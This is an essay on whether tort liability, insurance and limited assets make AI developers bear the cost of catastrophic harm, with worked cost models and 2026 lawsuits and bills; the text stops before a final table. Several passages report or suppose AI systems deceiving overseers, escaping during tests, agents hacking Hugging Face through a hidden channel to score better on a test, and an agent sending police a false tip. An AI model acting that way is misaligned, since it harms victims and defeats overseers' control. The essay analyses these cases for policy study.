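# Do liability, insurance and shared fate make AI developers bear the cost of catastrophe?

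## What it means for a harm to be priced into a developer's decisions

An externality is a cost that a decision imposes on people other than the decision-maker. Companies that build advanced AI systems create externalities when their products put strangers at risk. Lawyers and economists have proposed court damages, compulsory insurance and other measures to make these companies internalise the cost, which means bearing it and so taking it into account in their decisions.

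Gabriel Weil, a professor of tort law (the law under which people sue over injuries and most other civil wrongs), uses driving as an example in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*. Somebody choosing between driving and walking to work weighs the fuel, the time and the exercise, and usually chooses sensibly because those consequences fall on her. But if she hits a pedestrian, most of the harm falls on the pedestrian. If she expects to pay for the injury, she has a reason to put her phone away, slow down or skip an unnecessary trip. Exhaust fumes are an externality too, but a petrol tax deals with them better than lawsuits do, because each trip harms a great many people very slightly.

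People at risk could in theory bargain with whoever creates the risk. Polinsky and Shavell (2005), in *Economic Analysis of Law*, give reasons why they often don't: bargaining costs money, scattered victims struggle to act together, and many don't know they are in danger. These obstacles all apply to AI, where an unsafe release might endanger people in every country.

Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, thinks AI risk resembles the collision more than the fumes. A government can tax carbon dioxide by the ton, but nobody can measure how much risk a particular decision at an AI company adds. Once harm has happened, though, victims can often trace it, if imperfectly, to a particular system and the company behind it. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, respondents assigned primary responsibility for most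 risks to the developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. The survey is evidence of where experts think responsibility belongs, but not of what a developer expects to pay.

### How much to spend before a release

Suppose a developer has a new system almost ready and must decide how much more to spend on safety. Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, sets out the standard model of such a choice. Let x be spending on care, p(x) the probability of an accident given that spending, and h the harm if the accident happens. The total expected cost to society is

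x + p(x)h

and the best level of care is the one that makes this sum smallest. A developer that pays nothing for the harm looks only at x, and so spends as little as it can. A developer that must pay h whenever the accident happens faces the whole sum, and its cheapest choice is then also society's cheapest choice.

Some invented numbers help here. Let the harm be $2 billion, and let the developer choose among four safety budgets:

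| Safety spending | Chance of the harm | Expected harm | Total cost to everyone | Cost to a developer that bears half the harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 5% | $100 million | $100 million | $50 million |
| $10 million | 2.5% | $50 million | $60 million | $35 million |
| $30 million | 1% | $20 million | $50 million | $40 million |
| $60 million | 0.5% | $10 million | $70 million | $65 million |

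A developer that bears all of the harm spends $30 million, while one that bears half spends $10 million, because the further $20 million would save it only $15 million in expected payments. This leaves the chance of the accident at 2.5% instead of 1%, though the size of the gap depends on the numbers chosen. The $60 million budget is too much even from society's point of view, so a developer that internalises the full cost of harm would still leave some risk.

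"Spending on care" includes not only testing but also the revenue a developer gives up by waiting. Weil's example in the AXRP interview is a company that holds a system back for six months until researchers have better tools for examining it. Liability also affects customers. Shavell notes in *The Optimal Level of Corporate Liability* that when firms pay for the harm they do to strangers, product prices tend to rise to reflect it, and buyers then take the harm into account.

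All this assumes that the people running the company estimate the risk correctly and respond to it calmly. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, gives reasons to doubt this, including overconfident founders and competition for market share. Weil stresses that the expectation of liability is what changes a release decision. An enormous award five years after a release does not make that release safer if nobody at the company expected a lawsuit.

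Writers on AI liability also disagree about whether developers should bear the full cost. Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung worry that liability without proof of carelessness might hinder innovation, and AI may well benefit people who never pay for it. Weil replies that governments should subsidise those benefits directly, with grants or prizes. Excusing developers from paying for harm is also a subsidy, but a poorly targeted one. He accepts that it could make sense if liability destroyed more benefit than it prevented harm and there were no better way to reward the benefit. Whether those conditions hold is partly an empirical question, which the model cannot settle.

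### Misuse harm and misalignment harm

Misuse harm is harm that a person causes by using an AI system for a harmful purpose. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil gives the example of someone who gets around a model's safeguards and uses it to run a huge internet scam, with the system doing what its user wants.

Misalignment harm is harm from an AI system pursuing aims or taking actions that neither its developer nor its user intended. In Weil's example, a drug company puts an AI system in charge of recruiting volunteers for a risky clinical trial. When honest recruitment goes badly, the system deceives and pressures people into joining without telling its human overseers, and some volunteers suffer terrible side effects. The company wanted volunteers but did not intend the system to recruit them this way.

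Both kinds of harm can be far larger. A terrorist group might use a model to help build a biological weapon. A misaligned system might behave well until it has the chance to do much more damage than it could in one drug trial. Misalignment can also cause harm before release. Trout describes a model that copies itself to outside servers during testing and commits several major cybercrimes before anyone shuts it down.

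Whether misuse or misalignment caused the harm may matter a good deal to the developer, even if it matters little to the victims. Misuse always involves another wrongdoer whom a court can blame, but after a misalignment accident there may be nobody to sue except the companies that built and deployed the system.

### How a future harm reaches today's decision

Court damages are the most direct way to price harm into a developer's decisions, and how much a developer expects to pay depends on the legal rule. Negligence requires proof that the defendant failed to take reasonable care, while strict liability covers harm the defendant caused, whether or not it was careless. Courts may also award punitive damages on top of compensation, to punish or deter. In the United States, negligence is the usual rule, and Shavell notes that courts keep strict liability mainly for especially dangerous activities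 such as using explosives.

In the simple model, negligence and strict liability both produce the right amount of care. Suppose a court would treat the $30 million budget in the table as reasonable. The developer spends that amount under negligence because doing so frees it from liability, and under strict liability because that is its cheapest option. The rules differ over the remaining 1% chance of harm, for which the developer expects to pay $20 million under strict liability and nothing under negligence. So a careful developer under negligence has no financial reason to ask whether this release is worth $20 million of expected harm to other people, or whether it should release fewer systems. Shavell shows that negligence leads to too much of a risky activity for this reason, and Polinsky and Shavell extend the point to any behaviour that courts would find hard to regulate directly, including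 research and development.

Insurance replaces a possible future payment with a certain present one. Polinsky and Shavell show that if an insurer can see how careful a developer is and charges accordingly, the premium for full cover equals p(x)h, and the developer has the same incentive to take care as it would without insurance. In the table, raising safety spending from $10 million to $30 million would cut that premium from $50 million to $20 million. But if the insurer can't tell a careful developer from a careless one, the premium no longer rewards care, and the insurer bears the developer's risk. Economists call the resulting loss of caution moral hazard. In either case the premium replaces damages that the insurer will pay, so counting both as costs to the developer would be a mistake.

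A developer may also lose business and reputation. Customers who understand a product's risks will pay less for it, and Polinsky and Shavell conclude that if customers knew those risks perfectly, liability for harm to them would add nothing to the seller's incentives. Real customers know much less, and their caution mostly protects themselves. Trout, who works for a company that underwrites AI risks, finds that market pressure does much more to prevent accidents that hurt customers than accidents that hurt outsiders. If a developer's coding agent brings down a customer's platform, the customer can switch to another developer. If a scammer uses the developer's AI, the victims have no business to withdraw, and the scammer may have no reason to leave.

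Finally, the developer's staff, owners and investors may suffer in the disaster themselves. This needs no court or insurer, but it is a weak substitute for paying the full cost. Weil says in the AXRP interview that people who destroy the world also kill themselves, but they don't feel that as much as the deaths of eight billion people and the loss of all future civilisation.

### The priced share

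The priced share is the cost a developer expects to bear from a risk, divided by the total harm expected from that risk. For example, if a catastrophe would cause $2 billion of harm and there is a 50% chance that a court would then hold the developer liable for all of it, the developer would expect to pay $1 billion if it happened, and the priced share is one half.

The probability of the accident does not change the ratio of expected payment to expected harm, because it scales both equally. If the accident has a 1% chance of happening, the expected harm is $20 million and the expected payment is $10 million, which is still one half.

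The numerator also includes the developer's other costs. If the accident would also cost it $200 million in lost profits, whatever the court decided, the developer expects to bear $1.2 billion and the priced share rises to 0.6. The share can exceed one, because an embarrassing failure that does little damage may cost a company more in lost customers than it costs the victims.

In *Punitive Damages*, Polinsky and Shavell (1998) base their theory on the same reasoning. A chance of escaping liability weakens deterrence, and they think courts should ordinarily award punitive damages only to offset this effect. If a developer has a 50% chance of escaping liability, a total award of $4 billion for the $2 billion harm would bring the expected payment back to $2 billion.

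A low priced share doesn't prove that a developer is reckless. Under a negligence rule, a developer that takes exactly the care a court would require pays no damages, so damages add nothing to its priced share, even though the threat of liability has made it careful. A low share does show how little of the remaining harm the developer counts as its own cost when it decides whether to go ahead.

### Four sizes of harm

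Suppose a developer has $200 billion of recoverable assets. This is the amount claimants could collect from it after a disaster, which may be much less than its market value the day before. The developer faces four possible harms: losses of $2 billion, $200 billion and $10 trillion, and human extinction. These figures are illustrative.

Comparing deaths with money requires a value of a statistical life. This is the sum of what many people would pay for a small reduction in their own risk of dying, not the price of any particular person. If a million people would each pay $14.20 to remove a one-in-a-million risk of death, they would together pay $14.2 million to prevent one expected death. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) currently gives $14.2 million as the figure for analyses with a base year of 2025.

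| Harm | Size relative to the developer's recoverable assets | Equivalent in deaths at $14.2 million each |
|---|---|---|
| $2 billion | 1% | about 140 |
| $200 billion | 100% | about 14,000 |
| $10 trillion | 50 times | about 704,000 |
| Human extinction | no meaningful ratio | everyone |

A real disaster would mix deaths with injuries and destroyed property, so the last column only gives a sense of scale. Weil says in the AXRP interview that tort awards for deaths tend to be somewhat lower than regulators' valuations, in large part because they leave out what a life was worth to the person who lost it. So if a court was certain to hold the developer liable for a disaster that killed 704,000 people, the award would probably still fall short of $10 trillion, and the priced share would be below one even if the developer could pay in full.

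The table gives no dollar figure for extinction. Eight billion lives at $14.2 million each come to about $114 quadrillion, but the value per life is based on what people will pay for slightly safer roads, which is a poor guide to the value of everyone's survival. The total also leaves out everyone who would otherwise have lived later.

When this developer decides whether to release a system, which of the four harms does it count among its own costs? Does it matter whether the harm is caused by someone misusing the system or by the system itself?

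## When courts can make a developer pay for misuse and for a system's own acts

A developer has a reason to count one of these harms as its own cost if it expects to lose a lawsuit over it. In the United States, somebody who sues over an injury usually has to prove four things: the defendant owed her a duty of care, it breached that duty, the breach caused her injury, and she suffered a kind of damage for which courts award money. She loses if she fails to prove any one of them. If a developer gives a future claimant a 70% chance on each of duty, breach and causation, and treats the three as independent, her chance of winning is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%. The developer then expects to pay about $690 million if the $2 billion harm happens, a priced share of about one third.

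### Duty, breach, causation and damage

People who create a physical danger usually owe a duty of care to anyone they might foreseeably hurt. Courts are much more reluctant to find a duty to protect a stranger from someone else's violence, and usually look for a special relationship first. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), for example, California's Supreme Court held that a psychotherapist must take reasonable steps to protect a person whom a patient seriously threatens. It is an open question whether a chatbot company owes a similar duty to the people its users talk about hurting.

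In negligence law, breach means a failure to take reasonable care. Judges and juries often compare the defendant with careful companies in the same industry, which is difficult when the industry is a few years old and its safety practices keep changing. Even so, Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, says in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* that negligence law can push AI companies towards stronger testing and controls, much as it has in computer security.

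The claimant also needs evidence, and the developer holds most of it. Even with the training records and logs, nobody may be able to explain why a model did what it did. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, argues that this opacity systematically disadvantages claimants. Anat Lior of Drexel University, however, told Axios that if a self-driving car runs a red light, a court may infer fault from that alone, without looking inside the system. That example works because everyone knows the car should have stopped, but it is much harder to say at which of 10,000 messages a careful chatbot company would have called the police.

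Causation requires that the injury would not have happened without the developer's breach and that it was a reasonably foreseeable result of that breach. On the first point, a developer can often reply that a criminal would have found the same instructions in a textbook or got them from a rival's model. Several companies may also share the blame. Tran imagines a firm in Southeast Asia that builds a medical chatbot on an American company's open model. If the chatbot gives patients wrong information, the local firm's liability is fairly clear, but the American developer's is unsettled.

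The damage requirement can exclude much of the harm from a large accident. Courts award money for deaths, injuries and broken property. In ordinary negligence cases, they mostly refuse to compensate people who lost only money, because one accident can reduce sales at a great many businesses. If an AI agent shut down a payment network for a week, thousands of shops would lose sales, and most of them could recover nothing from a careless developer. Those unrecovered losses count in the denominator of the priced share but not in the numerator.

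### Defective products and dangerous activities

A claimant can sometimes avoid proving carelessness by suing over a defective product. Manufacturers are strictly liable when a product leaves the factory in a condition they didn't intend, such as a bottle with a crack in it. But a model that behaves badly was usually released in the condition its developer intended, so the claimant must challenge its design or lack of warnings. For those defects, many American courts ask whether a reasonable alternative would have reduced the danger, and the claimant needs much the same evidence as she would to prove negligence.

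It is also unclear whether AI software is a product. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people had become seriously ill after relying on a mushroom guide, and a federal appeals court held that the ideas in a book are not a product. The judges suggested that software might be a product if it fails to do what its makers designed it to do. Chatbots have features of both books and software. At an Illinois Senate subcommittee hearing, Bethany Abbate of the Software and Information Industry Association, a trade group, argued that AI changes constantly and responds to what people type, and that liability for the ideas it produces would violate the First Amendment's protection of free speech (Cutinello, 2026, *Illinois Senate subcommittee holds hearing on legislation to regulate AI*).

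In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims against the chatbot company Character.AI over a 14-year-old user's death, but only where they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas it expressed. The parties settled, so the case never reached a jury.

Strict liability also covers "abnormally dangerous" activities such as blasting. Courts ask whether the activity carries a serious risk that reasonable care cannot remove, and whether it is in common use. Many also weigh its value to the community. A claimant could argue that only a few companies train the most powerful models and that some of them warn of disaster themselves. A developer could answer that hundreds of millions of people use chatbots. Calo doubts that courts will take this route under current law, at least if they see AI as socially useful. He is probably right, because judges would hesitate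 to class a tool that people use for homework with explosives.

### When a criminal comes between the developer and the victim

If somebody misuses an AI system to hurt people, the developer can argue that the crime was the criminal's own choice. Lawyers call a later act a superseding cause if it cuts off an earlier wrongdoer's responsibility. After the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995, victims sued a company that they said had made the ammonium nitrate in the bomb. A federal appeals court rejected their claims in *Gaines-Tabb v. ICI Explosives* (1998) because it considered the bombing unforeseeable and independent of anything the company had done.

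A defendant can still be liable for harm caused by someone else's crime if the risk of that crime is what made the defendant's conduct negligent. For example, a landlord who ignores a broken front door after a series of burglaries cannot escape liability by blaming the next burglar. The same reasoning could apply to a developer that knew how criminals might use its model. Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, which campaigns for AI safety laws, told the Illinois senators that at least three leading developers have published evaluations acknowledging that their models may meaningfully help novices trying to build biological weapons. After an attack, a claimant could show a jury such an evaluation as evidence that the developer foresaw the crime.

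Foreseeability can matter under strict liability too. In *Yukon Equipment v. Fireman's Fund* (1978), thieves blew up a store of explosives to hide their theft. Alaska's Supreme Court ruled that the companies responsible for the explosives were strictly liable for the damage to nearby buildings, partly because it is not so unusual for thieves to destroy evidence.

Lawyers are now making these arguments in suits over violence by ChatGPT users. By September 2026, OpenAI faced more than 50 lawsuits over consumer harm and wrongful death (Harrison Dupré 2026, *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits*). Thirty were new claims over a mass shooting at Tumbler Ridge in British Columbia.

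Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026) describes 41 claims against OpenAI in a federal court in California over a shooting on 10 February 2026. Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people, six of them at a secondary school. OpenAI's safety system had flagged Van Rootselaar's ChatGPT account over conversations about gun violence, and the company closed it in June 2025 without telling the police. The claimants, who include relatives, survivors, the provincial government and the school district, allege that two employees who reviewed the account found the threat credible and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities.

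OpenAI asked the court in November to dismiss the claims, and its arguments go through most of the steps above:

- On duty, it argues that neither the company nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist, so a therapist's duty to protect third parties does not apply.
- On care, it says that it reviewed the account and concluded that the case did not meet its threshold for calling the police.
- On foreseeability, it points out that the user's activity fell from about 30 messages a day to about three from November 2025, and that none of more than 10,000 messages mentioned the school.
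- On product liability, it describes ChatGPT as a "dynamic online service" and not a static, tangible product.

It also invokes the First Amendment and has asked for the case to be heard in British Columbia instead. Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley scheduled a hearing on that request for 17 December.

A shooting at Florida State University in April 2025, which killed two people, has led to similar suits. OpenAI says it could not have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. It also argues that chatbots are not liable for the criminal use of factual information, as Field (2026) reports in *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. Florida's attorney general, who has brought his own case against the company, says ChatGPT told the accused man where to find the most students and what type of gun to use, according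 to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers debating competing proposals on AI liability in catastrophes*. The victims' families and survivors have since amended their claims. Mathur-Ashton (2026) reported on 25 November, in *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*, that OpenAI had asked the court to dismiss those too.

Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* describes other cases, including a suit over a Connecticut man who killed his mother and then himself. The lawyers say ChatGPT had encouraged him. OpenAI has blamed misuse even in a case with no criminal, arguing after a 16-year-old's suicide that his own "misuse" and "unforeseeable use" of ChatGPT had caused or contributed to his death.

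The allegation about the two employees, if true, gives the Tumbler Ridge claimants a stronger case on foreseeability than most victims of misuse will have. It also shows a weakness of negligence as an incentive. A developer that reviews dangerous accounts, or tests its models for dangerous skills, creates evidence that a claimant can later use against it. A court might find that failing to check was itself careless, but a developer can't be sure of that in advance.

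Victims sue the developer partly because the person who misused the system usually cannot pay. That person may be dead, in prison or impossible to find, and liability insurance generally excludes deliberate harm. Even if the victims win, the developer may owe much less than the full cost of the harm. In some American states, a jury can divide fault between a criminal and a careless company, and the company pays only its own percentage. If a jury put 80% of the fault for a $2 billion attack on the attacker, the developer would owe $400 million and the other $1.6 billion would go unpaid.

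### When a system acts on its own

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. According to a later legal complaint, summarised in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills without the classifiers that normally block high-risk cyber activity. About 1,200 agents communicated through a hidden channel, and about 700 joined the attack to look for data that would help them score better on the test. No user had told them to attack Hugging Face, so OpenAI cannot blame a criminal user for the attack.

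Hugging Face was the most obvious victim and had the clearest right to sue. Computer-crime statutes let hacking victims claim their losses, and a negligence claim was also possible. But Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said the company lacked the time and resources for a legal fight, according to Playtech's *OpenAI este dată în judecată după atacul asupra Hugging Face*. He instead asked OpenAI for $100 million in computing power. Playtech does not report that OpenAI agreed.

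Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit, sued OpenAI in a California court on 29 September. LASST says no AI agent attacked it, but that it had to divert staff and money to deal with the incident. It seeks an order barring OpenAI and its agents from accessing computers without permission, but no damages. OpenAI calls the case "completely without merit". If LASST wins, the order might make OpenAI's testing slower and more expensive, but nobody will receive compensation for the attack.

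California's anti-hacking law applies to people who knowingly access a computer without permission. LASST alleges that the agents did so "knowingly", and that OpenAI's employees or officers caused the access with actual knowledge or willful blindness (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing the next day that hacking laws could be of limited use in such cases because they require proof of intent, a standard written for human perpetrators. He urged Congress to adopt strict liability for AI developers (Roll Call, 2026, *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents*).

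A claimant suing for negligence doesn't have to prove what an agent knew, but must still show that OpenAI was careless and that harm of this kind was foreseeable. LASST's account that OpenAI switched off safeguards and gave agents tasks they couldn't solve as intended would help the claimant. A developer could reply that it had isolated the agents and that no reasonable company would have predicted their escape. Each incident weakens this argument, so OpenAI will find it harder to call the next escape unforeseeable. A developer is therefore least likely to pay for the first accident of its kind, and a catastrophe may well be such an accident.

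Victims may not know whom to sue. In May 2026 an attack forced RubyGems, a registry of shared software, to pause new signups. Independent researchers later linked the attack to OpenAI agents, partly because some of the packages had "oai" in their names (Dickinson Wright, *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent*, 2026). OpenAI says it is investigating. In October Anthropic disclosed that one of its internal agents had sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder (Kahn, *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, 2026). The police had treated the tip as spam and learned its origin only months later. If a developer expects some of its systems' wrongdoing to go undiscovered, it will expect to pay for less of the harm they cause.

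### The law in December 2026

Congress has not enacted a general rule on who pays when an AI system injures somebody, so American claimants mostly rely on the older law described above. The main state statute on this question is California's AB 316, which the governor signed in 2025. It stops a defendant from escaping liability by arguing that the AI acted on its own, but the defendant can still dispute causation and foreseeability.

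Illinois also has a new law, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. WGLT's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) describes its new reporting requirements for large developers. Individuals cannot sue under the law, as Legal Examiner's *Illinois's New AI Law Won't Let You Sue Over AI Harm* explains.

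The European Union has gone further with its revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must write into national law by 9 December 2026. The directive expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Claimants need not prove carelessness, and a court can presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. A third party's contribution to the damage does not reduce the manufacturer's liability, which should help victims of misuse. However, only individuals can claim, and only over products that a company has put on the market or into service, so the directive would have done little for Hugging Face. The EU also considered a separate AI Liability Directive, but Tran notes that it never became law.

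American legislators have proposed more liability laws than they have passed. Senators Josh Hawley and Dick Durbin introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would classify AI systems as products (Sen. Josh Hawley's office, *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims Against AI*, 2025). That would settle the argument over whether such software is a product, but claimants would still have to show a defect. In October 2026, Representative Lori Trahan proposed the CLAIM Act, a draft bill that would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, 2026).

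The AI Agent Accountability Act, which Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy announced on 1 October 2026, deals only with hacking. MeriTalk reports that a developer would face civil and criminal liability if it knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack and it failed to implement reasonable safeguards. People who run agents would be liable if they knowingly ran one that recklessly caused damage. The test for developers is close to negligence, and a claimant would no longer have to show that anyone at the company intended the break-in. The Act was still a proposal in November, according to Dickinson Wright.

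The broadest proposal is a template for state legislators, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*. It would declare the development, training and release of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose ones) an abnormally dangerous activity, so judges would not have to decide the question on which Calo expects them to say no. Developers would be strictly liable for any of the following:

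- 100 or more deaths
- substantial injury or illness to 500 or more people
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure
- more than $1 billion of property damage within twelve months

Every frontier developer that contributed to the model would be jointly liable, so victims could collect the full amount from any one of them. The thresholds create an oddly abrupt cutoff, because the families of 99 victims would still have to prove negligence under existing law. The attack on Hugging Face would probably fall below every threshold.

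Illinois considered the opposite approach in SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (Illinois General Assembly, 2026), which Cutinello describes as an OpenAI initiative. The bill would have protected frontier developers from liability for "critical harm", meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or at least $1 billion of property damage. It covered misuse involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and conduct by the system itself that would be a crime if a human did it. A developer that published and followed a safety protocol and published a transparency report would have been liable only if it caused the harm intentionally or recklessly, and not if it was merely negligent.

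OpenAI said the bill would reduce serious risks while still letting people and businesses use the technology, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026). Anthropic opposed it, telling CBS News that good transparency legislation should not be a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". The bill never left committee. The Senate sent it back to its Assignments Committee on 22 May, according to the legislature's record for SB3444 (2026).

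### Strict liability or negligence?

Weil (2025), in *The Case for AI Liability*, argues that negligence leaves out the most important decisions. If the driver of an SUV runs over a pedestrian, courts ask whether she was drunk, texting or speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether she should have bought a smaller car. Similarly, Weil expects courts to ask whether an AI developer used well-established safety techniques, but not whether it should have built such a system at all, given how little anyone knew about controlling it. Under strict liability, the developer would have to consider whether to build the system.

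He also gives an example of harm for which negligence law might hold nobody liable. A user tells an AI agent to start a profitable internet business, and the agent decides to send phishing emails and steal people's identities, hiding what it does. The user has done nothing wrong. To hold the developer liable, the victims would have to identify a specific precaution that it should have taken and that would have prevented the theft, and there may not be one. Weil helped design a Rhode Island bill, SB 358, to close this gap. The developer would be liable if the agent's conduct would be wrongful if a human did it, and if neither the user nor any company that had modified the system intended it or could reasonably have foreseen it. The bill therefore covers only harm from misalignment, and ordinary law would still apply if the user had wanted the phishing emails.

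Weil thinks liability works even when people disagree about how dangerous AI is, since the developer pays for the harm that happens. That is true of the payment, but the developer's incentive to prevent harm still depends partly on its own estimate of the risk. A developer that puts the chance of a disaster at one in a million, when it is really one in a hundred, will expect to pay 10,000 times too little.

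Several Republican senators at the September hearing also worried about falling behind China, and Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas thinks differing state rules would stifle innovation and hurt smaller developers. Weil answers that if AI is as valuable as its supporters believe, companies will still have strong reasons to invest in it after paying for its harms. He adds that strict liability doesn't impose a list of requirements that could vary from state to state. That seems overstated, since one state might set its threshold at 100 deaths and another at ten, but strict liability is certainly simpler than fifty safety codes.

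Open-weight models are a harder problem. Once a developer publishes a model's trained parameters, anyone can run or modify the model, and the developer can't monitor its use or recall it. Under the Future of Life Institute's bill, the developer would be strictly liable for five years for reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm from any use of the model or of models derived from it. Kahn warns that strict liability could curtail open-source AI. A developer that gives its model away earns little from it directly but would still have to pay for disasters, so it might well stop releasing open models. Supporters of strict liability can reply that they want developers to reconsider irreversible releases of dangerous models. But developers would also have a reason to withhold open models whose benefits to others exceed their risks. Weil recommends subsidies for such cases, which a legislature would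 have to be willing to fund.

Developers may also pass the cost on to their customers. Dickinson Wright describes a large provider whose updated terms make business customers "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes. An injured stranger can still sue the developer despite such a contract, but the developer may then use it to make the customer reimburse it. The customer is often less able to make the model safe. The Future of Life Institute's bill would void such reimbursement agreements for catastrophic harm. Developers could still raise prices to reflect the harm, but in the standard model this is one of the purposes of liability.

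Mark Geistfeld of New York University objects to strict liability because many victims already have insurance of their own, such as health cover. If an AI system injures someone and she runs up a $50,000 hospital bill, her health insurer pays it. Under strict liability the developer's insurer may pay for the same bill again, and the public funds both policies through health premiums and the price of AI products. In *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, Geistfeld (2026) argues that strict liability could therefore leave potential victims worse off even if it makes AI safer, unless the gain in safety is worth more than the extra insurance costs.

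Whether it is worth more is an empirical question. Health insurers can sometimes recover their money from the victim's award, which reduces the duplication but adds legal work. The objection is strongest against strict liability for every minor injury involving AI. It is much weaker against a rule that applies only after 100 deaths, which would add few claims in an ordinary year and could improve safety much more.

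### How each rule changes the chance of being held liable

Some more invented numbers show how the rules compare. Suppose a claimant in a misuse case has a 60% chance of establishing a duty, a 50% chance of proving breach and a 50% chance of proving causation. If the system acted on its own, suppose the chances are 80%, 40% and 80%. Duty and causation are easier to prove when no criminal was involved, but it is harder to identify a precaution that would have prevented the harm. Suppose also that a defect is as hard to prove as a breach, and that the chance of proving recklessness is only 5%.

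| Rule | What the claimant has to prove | Misuse harm | Harm from the system's own acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Duty, breach and causation | 15% | 26% |
| Product liability | Defect and causation | 25% | 32% |
| Rhode Island SB 358 | Causation, if the system's act was plainly wrongful and everyone else was innocent; otherwise as for negligence | 15% | 80% |
| Future of Life Institute's model bill | Causation | 50% | 80% |
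| Illinois SB 3444 | Duty, recklessness and causation | 1.5% | 3% |

For a misuse attack that causes $2 billion in harm, the developer's expected payment would be $300 million under negligence, $1 billion under the model bill and $30 million under SB 3444. These figures assume that a victim sues and that the developer can pay the full award.

Strict liability removes most of the doubt about whether a developer is liable when a system acts on its own, because victims no longer have to show carelessness, which was the hardest thing to prove. In a misuse case, the developer can still argue that the criminal's choice relieves it of liability. The Future of Life Institute's bill stops a developer from pleading that its model acted autonomously, but doesn't stop it from blaming a user's crime. A judge applying the bill to a biological attack might follow the explosives store case and make the developer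 pay, or follow the fertiliser case and award the victims nothing. Legislators could settle this with one sentence, as the EU has tried to do for defective products.

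## Harms larger than the developer's assets

A court can order a developer to pay $10 trillion, but victims cannot collect more than the developer has. Economists call people and companies judgment-proof if they own too little to pay the damages a court could order. Even a company with $200 billion is judgment-proof if it can cause a $10 trillion disaster.

Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, explains how limited assets weaken the incentive to prevent accidents. Someone with $30,000 treats a $100,000 liability exactly like a $30,000 one, because she loses everything either way. He also imagines an electricity company with $100 million of assets that is deciding whether to build a nuclear plant. An accident could cause billions of dollars in losses, but the company can lose only $100 million. It may therefore build a plant that it shouldn't, and then spend too little on running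 it safely.

### How much safety the developer buys

Let x again be spending on care and p(x) the chance of an accident, and now let H be the harm and A the developer's recoverable assets. Under strict liability, a developer that expects to lose any lawsuit chooses x to minimise

x + p(x) · min(H, A)

where min(H, A) means whichever of the two is smaller. The total cost to society is still

x + p(x) · H

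A developer that is liable for a harm pays for all of it only if its assets, A, are large enough. Otherwise it pays A, and so behaves as though the harm were only that large.

The size of the gap depends on how quickly safety spending reduces the risk. A simple assumption is

p(x) = p₀ · e^(−kx)

where p₀ is the chance of a disaster with no safety spending and k measures how well the spending works. Let p₀ be 10% and k be 1 per $1 billion, so that each further $1 billion removes about 63% of the remaining risk. The developer has $200 billion of recoverable assets, and the disaster would cause $10 trillion of harm.

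One more dollar of safety spending lowers the developer's expected payment by k × p × A dollars. The developer keeps spending until this saving falls to one dollar, which happens when p = 1/(kA). For example, when the risk is 1%, another $1 million of safety work saves the developer $2 million in expected damages, so it does the work. It stops when the risk reaches 0.5%, because another $1 million would then save only $1 million. By then it has spent about $3.0 billion.

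From society's point of view, the developer should keep spending until p = 1/(kH), which is 0.01%. That takes about $6.9 billion in total. The extra $3.9 billion would cut the expected harm from $50 billion to $1 billion, but would save the developer less than $1 billion in expected damages.

Richer developers do better, though they need to be very rich:

| Recoverable assets | Safety spending the developer chooses | Risk of the $10 trillion disaster | Expected harm |
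|---|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | $0.7 billion | 5% | $500 billion |
| $200 billion | $3.0 billion | 0.5% | $50 billion |
| $1 trillion | $4.6 billion | 0.1% | $10 billion |
| $10 trillion | $6.9 billion | 0.01% | $1 billion |

A developer with $10 billion or less in assets would spend nothing on precautions. Shavell proves more generally that, under strict liability, injurers with very few assets take no care, and that above some level of assets, their care rises with their wealth.

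These figures assume that the developer knows the probabilities, cares only about its expected costs, has no insurance, and is certain to lose the lawsuit and hand over everything it owns. They also assume that safety spending changes the chance of the disaster but not its size, and doesn't reduce the assets left for victims. The results also depend on the smooth curve relating safety spending to risk. If nobody knew how to get the risk below 0.5% at any price, a richer developer would spend no more on safety than this one does, although it would have a stronger reason not to release the system.

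Under the same assumptions, damages give the developer these priced shares for the four harms:

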